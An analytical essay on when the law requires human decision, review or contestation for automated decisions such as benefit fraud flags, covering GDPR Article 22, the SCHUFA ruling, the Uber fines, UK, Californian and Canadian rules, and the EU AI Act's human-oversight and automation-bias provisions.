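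Huq adds that a human has little to contribute where the law fixes a closed list of relevant facts. If savings above a limit disqualify a claimant, their reasons for saving make no difference. But a claimant can say that the state has counted somebody else's savings as theirs, the kind of mistake that harmed Taylor. For such cases, Huq would rather have the state audit the system and repair its data than correct one decision at a time. He thinks that individual corrections could delay the repair.

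Huq's alternative is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so about 30 in 100 of the claims that a fraud model scores at 30 per cent are fraudulent. Huq uses the term more broadly, to require that the system not rely on flawed training data, that it meet the industry's common performance standards, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves the details open, and an industry's common standards may be poor. He also rules out machine decisions where there is too little historical data, where nobody can measure the outcome of interest, or where the decision has an ethical component.

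This case defeats the argument from dignity to the extent that the argument assumes people show claimants more respect than machines do. Someone can still hold that a machine's decision is wrong in principle, but must then explain how four minutes of an officer's time would correct that wrong. Huq also defeats individual justice as a *general* ground for a right to a human decision, because many official decisions are predictions or apply fixed rules. But a decision to waive a repayment for hardship involves moral judgment, so under the limits Huq places on his own argument, a person should still make it.

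Findings of fault are another exception, although Huq gives them less weight. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. The owner is out and believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Both beliefs may be reasonable, but only the friend's depends on the screen's actual colour.

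Huq accepts that this matters when officials establish a past fact to assign responsibility, because a penalty based on what people usually do gives them no incentive to behave well. He sets the point aside because deterrence is the state's interest and most government models make predictions. But a fraud flag is an allegation about something the claimant has already done. If the office accuses a claimant because people with similar incomes cheated, the claimant has a complaint of their own. An officer who looks only at the score doesn't answer that complaint, because the claimant needs evidence about their own case.

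The accountability argument survives Huq's critique because he doesn't treat accountability as a separate ground for a right to a human decision. Allan's version of the participation argument also survives. Neither argument requires a human to make the original decision.

### Decision, review, explanation and contestation

Huq uses "human decision" for both an original decision and a later review. It helps to distinguish these from each other and from two other things an office might owe a claimant.

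| Entitlement | What the office must do | What the claimant may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Have a person judge the claim before the result takes effect | Knowledge of the reasons, or any way to object |
| Human review | Have a person reconsider the result afterwards | A say in the review, if the reviewer only rereads the file |
| Explanation | Tell the claimant why the claim failed | Any means of changing the result |
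| Contestation | Let the claimant challenge the result, with a chance of changing it | A person's judgment at the start |

The benefits office could have an officer judge every flagged claim but not let claimants challenge refusals. If the officer made a mistake about the claimant who received two months' wages in one payment, the claimant could do nothing about it. Allowing challenges would help little if the office concealed the flag, because the claimant wouldn't know what to explain.

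Conversely, the office could let the model stop a claim automatically and send the claimant a notice that one month's income was double the usual amount. The claimant uploads a payslip, the program corrects the dates, and payment resumes. The claimant has successfully contested a decision that no person made or reviewed. This works because the claimant and the office agree on what counts as income. A claimant who thinks the office shouldn't treat irregular pay as suspicious needs a person who can consider an objection to the rule.

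If nobody defines what the reviewer must do, a human review gives the claimant less than it seems to. European data-protection law gives some people a right to human intervention, but there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that the state must follow fair procedures before it takes something from a person. They want this right as well as regulation of whole systems, so their proposal has room for both Huq's audits and a remedy for Taylor. Their models include American schemes for disputing credit-card charges and for handling online copyright complaints, in which private companies already handle large numbers of challenges.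 They warn that people can't challenge a decision meaningfully without notice and transparency, and that reviewers who trust the machine too much may be biased against challenges.

The surviving arguments support contestation better than they support a human decision. Contestation gives the claimant a chance to speak and obliges the office to answer for a particular result. But unlike an original human decision, it protects only people who object. Claimants who are ill or afraid of the office may never object. For them, it matters more to have a sound system, as Huq demands, and a careful officer who notices the problem unprompted.

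### What people choose when agency and results conflict

If everyone badly wanted a human decision, people should be reluctant to give it up for a better result. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested this in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, with three experiments on financial and romantic decisions. They report 841 participants in total, but the samples they describe (211, 210 and 210) add up to 631.

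Each participant compared an algorithm with a human expert. Either could leave the participant the final say or act without asking, and either could offer a high or a low benefit, which made 16 combinations. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income for an expected return of 3 or 21 per cent. Their average preference between the algorithm and the expert was 3.75, which didn't differ significantly from the scale's midpoint of 4. The algorithm's return accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation in preferences, the expert's return for 20 per cent, and having the final say for 2 per cent or less. In the second experiment, participants had a real pound to invest. Returns again had large effects, but having the final say had no significant effect.

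The third experiment involved finding a date, with matches that were 75 or 95 per cent accurate. Control now accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation when the algorithm offered it and 13 per cent when the expert did, compared with 10 and 8 per cent for accuracy. Participants slightly preferred the human expert overall, with an average score of 3.5. But the average rose to 5.55 when only the algorithm left them the final say, so it appears that many would accept an algorithm to keep control.

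Schaap and colleagues conclude that the weight people give to agency depends on the context. The size of the benefits may also have mattered, since a 21 per cent return is seven times a 3 per cent return, while the better dating service was only moderately more accurate. With one pound at stake, people also risked little by giving up control.

The results count against the idea that people reject algorithms simply because algorithms are machines. They apply less to benefit claims, because "agency" in these experiments means the final say over one's own money or date, whereas claimants never had the final say over their claims and don't choose who assesses them. Attitudes may also differ between countries.

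People's preferences can show what they would give up, and therefore which procedures they are likely to accept or use, but not what an institution owes them. A defendant who gives up a jury trial for a quicker hearing still had a right to the jury, and many people would like a personal banker without being entitled to one. A majority that prefers fast automated payments can't waive a hearing for a claimant whose payment the system has wrongly stopped.

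## When the law treats a decision as automated

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a claimant's rights against an algorithmic decision depend partly on what the officer did. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, has special rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Those rules don't apply if a person took enough part in the decision, even if it relied mostly on a model's output.

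This threshold can work against claimants. Suppose one benefits office lets its model stop claims automatically, while another has an officer glance at each flag first. If the glance counts as human involvement, claimants at the second office lose the special protections for automated decisions and get only a brief check in return. This gives offices a reason to add a reviewer and spend as little as possible on the review. Regulators and courts have therefore had to decide how much human involvement is enough.

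### Article 22 GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect because it changes what the state pays the claimant. Choosing which advert someone sees generally has neither kind of effect, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out.

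*Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarises three exceptions. An organisation may decide by purely automated means if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law permits it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that permits automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

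A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and someone who needs the money for rent can't freely refuse consent. So the office can have its model stop claims automatically only if a law allows it.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, distinguishes two points at which human intervention appears in Article 22. A decision is not "solely automated" if a person takes a meaningful part before it is made. A review afterwards, at the claimant's request, is a safeguard for a decision that remains automated. An organisation with no exception to rely on therefore can't make an automated decision lawful by offering an appeal.

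### The European test of involvement

The GDPR doesn't define how much a person must do for a decision not to count as automated. European data protection authorities tried to settle this in joint guidelines, which the Dutch draft quotes. Under these guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person reviewing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

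A job description and a training record can show whether a reviewer has authority and competence, but the reviewer also has to consider the data in each case. An office could therefore employ a well-trained officer with full authority and still make solely automated decisions on days when that officer is too busy to open the files.

The guidelines also treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies a computer-generated profile without any actual influence on the result. It is unclear how this applies to an expert who reads every file and almost always agrees with an accurate model. The expert rarely has "actual influence" if the phrase means that the result differed from the model's output, but always has it if the phrase means that the expert would have changed the result given a reason to. The second reading fits the guidelines better because they call for authority and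 competence, which a reviewer can have without disagreeing with the model.

Flagging a case can also cause harm before anyone reviews it. In advice to the Dutch government, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use automated risk scoring, without a specific law, to select cases for a person to assess. They must first examine and address the risk of discrimination, and re-examine it periodically. In a letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) added that significant consequences may begin only after meaningful human intervention, and that selection must not automatically have other significant consequences.

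By this standard, Britain's checks on benefit advances could be a problem, although Dutch guidance doesn't apply there. If a claimant misses a rent payment while waiting for an agent to look at a flagged request, the flag may have had a significant effect before any human intervened.

Public bodies may also struggle to prove that their reviewers do their job. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, listed three concerns the authority had raised about its selection tools. One was that meaningful human intervention didn't always follow a selection, or that the administration couldn't yet show that it did.

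### When the score is the decision

Often, one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21, usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the decisions. She complained to the regulator in the state of Hesse without success, then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

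The judges identified three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. They held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for its effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The woman couldn't then use Article 22 against the agency, which knew how it had calculated the score, because the agency wouldn't have made a decision. The lender couldn't explain the calculation because it had never seen it. To close this gap, the court held that the agency's score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

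The ruling makes it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve the result. If a bank clerk signs each refusal but almost always follows the score, the credit agency has already made the decision. Other authorities and courts have continued in this direction. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA two months later to explain individual scores.

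The phrase "draws strongly", like a count of how often reviewers disagree, doesn't distinguish a clerk who follows the score without looking at anything else from one who checks the application each time and finds that the score was right. The court relied on a finding about what usually happened after a low score, which doesn't distinguish them either. Perhaps the court didn't have to distinguish them, since the woman needed an explanation from SCHUFA whichever clerk she got.

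The ruling's implications are less clear for the benefits office, which both runs the model and stops the claim. Because the office can answer for both steps, its claimants don't face the gap between two organisations. But the court's broad understanding of "decision" doesn't depend on that gap. If officers stop nearly every claim that the model flags, a claimant could argue that the flag is effectively the decision. The office would then have to show that its officers really assess the files.

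### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam court

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered this kind of proof in April 2023, when it ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers, some of whom had lost their accounts, wanted their data and an explanation of the automated decisions about them.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that these were human decisions because employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not, because Uber hadn't shown that the review was much more than a symbolic act. Uber hadn't established what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

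In Ola's case, the court also treated the company's fraud scores and the earnings profiles it used to allocate rides as automated decisions. These are less visible than a dismissal, because a driver who gets fewer good rides may never learn that any decision took place.

The rulings put the burden of proof on the company, which is fair because a driver can't see what a risk team does. They also suggest that useful evidence would show how long reviewers spent on a case, what they knew about the software, and what they did to hear the driver's side. This would prove much more than the statement that two employees looked at the case.

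### The 2026 fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824.99 million euros for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. It was the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, but the case began in France. A human-rights association complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, CNIL.

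Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Toby Sterling of Reuters reports that the company temporarily suspended drivers when its systems flagged them for taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and the Dutch regulator found that persistently low ratings sometimes led to permanent deactivation by computer. CNIL says the regulator classed all these deactivations as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers couldn't earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

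The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two violations, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is for leaving humans out of the decisions. The total fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that none became permanent without human review, and that drivers could dispute them. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber also said it had discontinued the practices years ago.

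These replies concern different parts of the case. The denial about permanent deactivations is a factual claim, and if Uber can prove it, Uber may be cleared of that part of the violation. The brevity of the suspensions bears on whether they affected drivers significantly, not on whether they were automated, and a few days without income can matter a great deal to someone who lives from week to week. Drivers could dispute a suspension only after the decision, so that opportunity would help Uber only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. The number of drivers affects the size of the fine more than whether there was a violation, and 126 covers only one of the years and one of the reasons.

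IO+ expects regulators and courts to use the case to distinguish a system that flags cases for a person from one whose recommendation is in effect the decision, but the ruling may not settle where that line falls. The authority says that nobody took part in the decisions, so the judges could uphold the fine without saying how much human involvement would have been enough. They would have to decide that only if Uber proved that reviewers existed and the authority replied that they merely approved the software's output.

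Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land and Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers*. Its challenges to two earlier Dutch fines, from 2023 and 2024, are also pending. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 per cent of the total value of announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge, so the amount of Uber's latest fine, and perhaps the findings, could change.

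### The Dutch guidance and the benefits office

The Dutch authority had already advised organisations on how to avoid such a violation. It published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the guidance under four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The March draft has the same structure and explains each heading with examples and questions. The authority says in the draft that the document isn't a checklist, because not every question fits every process.

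**Human.** Reviewers should be able to consider facts that the algorithm ignores. In one of the draft's examples, a misplaced comma produces an exceptionally high amount, which an algorithm flags as possible fraud but a person recognises as a typing error. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. The authority warns that if reviewers are not free to judge which information is relevant, the decision could still count as solely automated. Reviewers also need to understand in general terms how the algorithm reaches its results. If no single person can know both the subject and the software, the draft suggests using a team.

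The benefits officer has some room of this kind, since they can phone a few claimants a day. But they see a flag without knowing what produced it, so they have little idea whom to phone.

**Technology and design.** The display can push a reviewer towards the algorithm's answer. A risk score in red suggests fraud before the reviewer has read anything, and a score of 0.5 means little to someone who doesn't know what it is based on or how other people score. The authority suggests showing the specific risk instead of a general score, and mixing randomly chosen cases with the flagged ones so that reviewers can't assume every case is suspicious. The benefits office could easily make ten of the 120 files ordinary claims without a flag, so that the officer would have to read a file to know what to do with it.

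**Process.** The authority sets no minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it considers daily quotas a danger. It also considers when the reviewer gets involved, since someone who only checks a finished result has less influence than someone who uses the algorithm's information to reach a conclusion. Reviewers must be allowed to overrule the algorithm without fear of punishment, and must do so when necessary. The draft describes a handbook for Polish employment advisers which said that the system recorded every change. A trainer also warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. An adviser with full legal authority to make corrections could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to make them.

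**Governance.** Managers have to remain responsible for the process, test it with reviewers before introducing it, and monitor it afterwards. They can count how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, which the authority treats as a starting point for investigation. They can also insert wrong outputs to see whether reviewers notice. According to the draft, however, monitoring may itself make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm.

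Under this guidance, the answer depends on what was flagged in each of the office's 120 files. Four minutes is enough for a meaningful decision about a shared bank account. When the flag concerns irregular income, the officer usually can't learn the relevant facts in that time, so the decision to stop the claim may be solely automated even though the officer clicked the button. The office could comply by giving the officer more time for income flags only. If it kept the current process, it would need a law that permits automated decisions and protects claimants.

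The guidance is weak because a manager can satisfy many of its questions on paper. *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) summarizes responses to the draft. Several respondents asked how to avoid making the reviewer responsible for the whole process. Others warned that a reviewer's involvement can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. An officer who phones the employer can discover that a flag is wrong without knowing how the model produced it, although the officer needs some idea of what to ask about. Some respondents therefore went too far when they thought that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the algorithm in understandable terms.

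The authority left two other parts of Article 22 for later. Its press release for the final version, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), says the document doesn't settle what counts as a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly. An EDPS (2026) checklist for EU institutions is also limited in scope. It helps them assess how mature their human oversight is, but it isn't designed as a formal test of compliance.

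### The United Kingdom's version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

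Parliament put the word "meaningful" in the statute but didn't define it. In the EU, the word appears only in guidelines. Article 22D allows the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations declaring that certain cases do or don't have meaningful human involvement. These regulations could give organisations certainty, for example by stating that approving a decision without opening the file doesn't count. A government could also use them to declare that a hurried check is enough.

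The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, says in its 2026 draft guidance that designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. This is the only workable reading, because if design counted, no decision would ever be solely automated. British law therefore treats a decision as solely automated unless a person is involved in that individual case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control doesn't require a person to be involved in each case.

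The larger change is that the UK now generally permits automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The EU prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. The UK keeps its old restrictions mainly for sensitive data. A decision about a disability benefit that depends on health records would fall under them, while a decision based only on wages might not. For an ordinary claim, a British office therefore faces fewer restrictions than a Dutch one if its decision counts as "solely automated", and has less reason to hire a reviewer just to avoid that label.

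The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a person to "accept, reject or influence the decision". Even an unused opportunity keeps a decision out of this category. For example, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer had an hour to object before it took effect but never reviewed it.

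The Act allows the police exemptions from the safeguards, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation. A force that uses an exemption must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may never hear about the automated decision, so the human reviewer may be the only person able to correct it.

### California's version

California's privacy regulations also cover decision-making technology only if it processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that use it for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs or healthcare, must comply by 1 January 2027.

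The regulations define substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. This is narrower than the word "substantially" suggests, because a clerk who relies heavily on a score may still count as involved. To count, the person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

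These conditions closely resemble the European ones, but they are part of the binding text and are more specific about understanding the output. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for example by supplying a score that was a key factor in it, but the California Privacy Protection Agency dropped this provision. As a result, a bank employee who understands a credit score, reads the application and then gives the score great weight makes a human decision in California. In the EU, under *SCHUFA*, the score itself could still be an automated decision by the credit agency that supplied it.

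The regulations apply to businesses, so a Californian welfare office could ignore them. For organisations that each regime does cover, the tests give different results for the same reviewer:

| Test | The reviewer approves every output without opening the file | The reviewer reads the file but can't interpret the score |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Automated | Probably automated, if competence includes understanding the algorithm, as the Dutch authority expects |
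| UK, general rule | Almost certainly automated | Uncertain, because the Act doesn't define "meaningful" |
| UK, intelligence services | Not automated, if the reviewer could have rejected the output | Not automated |
| California | Automated | Automated |

### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law published in November 2025, would amend Article 22. It would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. PPC Land reports that an organisation could then rely on automation alone even if a human could make the decision.

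This would matter most for contracts. At present, someone can argue that an automated decision isn't "necessary" for a contract because an employee could have made it. The proposal would remove that argument, so a lender could automate refusals without showing that it had too many applications for its staff to handle.

PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the new text. Uber could more easily have argued that its contracts with drivers justified automatic deactivation, but it would still have had to tell drivers about the decisions and give them a way to obtain human intervention. The proposal also keeps the word "solely", so organisations and regulators would still dispute whether a reviewer had done enough.

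In late August 2026, PPC Land still described the Omnibus as a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, must agree on a text before it can become law, and until then the existing Article 22 applies.

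## Legal duties to assign a competent overseer

Whether Article 22 applies depends on how much a person contributed to a decision. Other laws require an organisation to put a capable person in charge of a system. The broadest is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Under it, the benefits office would need a competent overseer whether or not the officer's four minutes per file counted as human involvement.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. If the benefits office bought its fraud model, the vendor is the provider and the office is the deployer. If the office built the model itself, it is both.

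These duties apply only to high-risk systems. These systems include AI in products that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices, and AI for purposes listed in the AI Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

### What the provider must build in

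Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a provider knows that offices tend to treat a flag as proof of fraud, a warning in the manual may therefore not be enough.

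The provider can build a safeguard into the system, such as a screen that hides the score until the officer has read the file. It can also specify a safeguard for the deployer to put in place, such as a limit on files per day. Both kinds of safeguard must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

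1. Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it sufficiently.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

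An overseer who understands the fraud model's limitations would know, among other things, that it makes errors on irregular pay. Interpretation matters because a score of 80 could mean that 80 in 100 similar claims were fraudulent, or only that the claim ranks as more suspicious than 80 per cent of the others. If one claim in 100 is fraudulent, a claim that scores 80 in the second sense is very probably honest.

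The "safe state" is less obvious in an office than in a factory, where a machine is usually safe once it stops. If stopping the fraud model left every new claim waiting for a score, claimants would go without money, so the vendor would have to make sure claims went to staff instead.

Much of what Article 14 requires matches the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Understanding the system and interpreting its output give the overseer epistemic access, and being able to override or stop it gives them causal power. Article 14 doesn't mention the overseer's intentions, and it doesn't require them to override the system regularly, although Wagner would require this. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so an overseer can be on the loop.

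### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm one in 100. In practice the second check probably helps less than this, because a stranger who closely resembles the wanted person may fool both of them. It helps even less if the second person knows what the first one concluded.

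The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Lawmakers can therefore drop the second check where a mistake may do the most harm, since a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### What the deployer must supply

Even a well-designed override button from a vendor is no use if the officer has no time to use it. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

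The Act doesn't define "competence", "training", "authority" or "support" for particular jobs. Competence and training presumably include knowing both the benefit rules and the model's typical mistakes. An officer lacks authority if a supervisor cancels the officer's reversals. Time fits best under "support", and an office that allows four minutes for a case needing twenty has arguably not provided enough support. But a regulator would have to argue this, because Article 26 sets no minimum time.

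The vendor could make the duty more definite through its instructions for use, which deployers must follow. If the instructions set a maximum of 40 income flags per officer per day, the office would have to comply. But a vendor has little commercial reason to set such a limit, which would make its product more expensive to run than a competitor's.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the purposes listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This law is separate from the pending proposal to change Article 22. The December 2027 date applies to systems for managing staff, as the Italian union leader Pietro Serbassi notes in Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026), and to systems for public benefits. Until that date, neither article obliges the office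 to train its officer.

### The duty to be aware of a bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other psychological bias, although overseers can have others, such as distrusting an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person.

The provider controls the screen and the instructions, so the clause can at least require warnings and a display that doesn't encourage automatic agreement. Laux and Ruschemeier also describe measures researchers have suggested to counter racial and gender bias in American courts, such as prompts in the work interface, a slower pace, simpler tasks, and records that reveal patterns across many decisions. They warn that providers may treat the clause as a duty to notify and only tell overseers that automation bias exists.

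They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and a provider that never checks whether its warning works can't know whether oversight is effective. This is a good argument for making providers test their systems with users. It is a less convincing argument for holding providers responsible for every overseer's state of mind, since the clause only requires them to enable awareness, as far as is proportionate.

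Many causes of automation bias are also outside the provider's control. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the social environment. The deployer controls several of these, but the clause about the bias addresses only the provider. They therefore propose reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that "competence" and "training" include awareness of the bias. They call this interpretation plausible, but a deployer could object that Article 26 never mentions the bias.

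Repeated warnings about automation bias may also lead an overseer to reject sound outputs. For instance, an overly suspicious officer would reject a model's correct recommendations to approve claims, and so refuse people money they were entitled to. A provider worried about fines might prefer such overcaution, because the harm would fall on the deployer and the affected people. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that by naming only automation bias, the legislators may have chosen to tolerate human mistakes as long as power doesn't shift to the machine.

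Enforcement is even harder because awareness is an internal state, although courts do establish such states, for example when they decide whether a defendant acted intentionally. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias, if it occurred, could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed to make overseers aware of it. This would be weak evidence, because an officer who knows about the bias may still accept a flag unchecked when 40 files remain at the end of a shift.

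Someone would also have to prove that automation bias occurred. One wrongly confirmed output is rarely enough proof, because a careful officer can make the same mistake. Psychologists usually detect the bias in experiments with many decisions, and recreating an office's process as an experiment after a complaint would be slow and expensive. A standard test for individuals might help one day, but psychologists still dispute how well a comparable test for unconscious social bias predicts behaviour.

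People sometimes disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier adapt a hiring example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job. The system selects 40 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women for interviews. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent minimum that the provider set for fairness. An overseer might still accept the selection because one more woman would have closed the gap. That could be automation bias or a reasonable judgement about a small sample, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind the overseer to the provider's threshold.

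Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is currently the only viable proof. A psychologist could examine the screen, the training and the workload, and check time stamps for lapses of attention. If an officer confirmed 100 income flags within ten seconds each, the expert could reasonably say that nobody had read the files. For the longer term, Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to the latest research on the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also reports that it is difficult to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

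A provider can avoid these duties if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a supporting task. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give a supporting tool much more influence than its provider intended, and that no authority reviews the provider's assessment in advance. The gap is limited, however, because a system for a listed purpose always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, as the benefits model does.

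Meeting both articles also does not settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after *SCHUFA*, a court could still treat the score as the decision if trained officers nearly always followed it.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the human role depend on what is at stake. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the directive, which binds most federal departments but not companies or provinces.

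Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. The levels reflect the consequences for people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things. At Level I, decisions have little or no impact, and the effects are easy to reverse. At Level IV, the impact is very high and the effects are irreversible.

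At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must take part at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision. The directive's training requirements also become stricter at higher levels.

This design lets a department automate permit renewals and spend its officers' time on more serious decisions, such as refusals of asylum. But the boundary between Levels II and III matters a great deal, and the department answers the questionnaire about its own system. A manager who thinks a stopped benefit has moderate, short-term effects may put the fraud model at Level II, while a claimant who loses their flat as a result would disagree. Departments must publish the results, so outsiders can at least challenge them.

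Even at Level III, the final decision could be quasi-automation, depending on the person's training and on what the department means by taking part.

### California's duty to corroborate

According to a summary in the National Law Review, California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, is the first state law in the United States to require meaningful human oversight of automated decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers private and public employers.

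The final text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The law doesn't require the corroboration to be independent. In June, the bill still called for an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer, according to *SB 947* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment. The final version lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, work products and witness interviews. The summary in the National Law Review advises employers to make sure that reviewers can "independently verify" outputs,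 which is good practice but more than the law requires.

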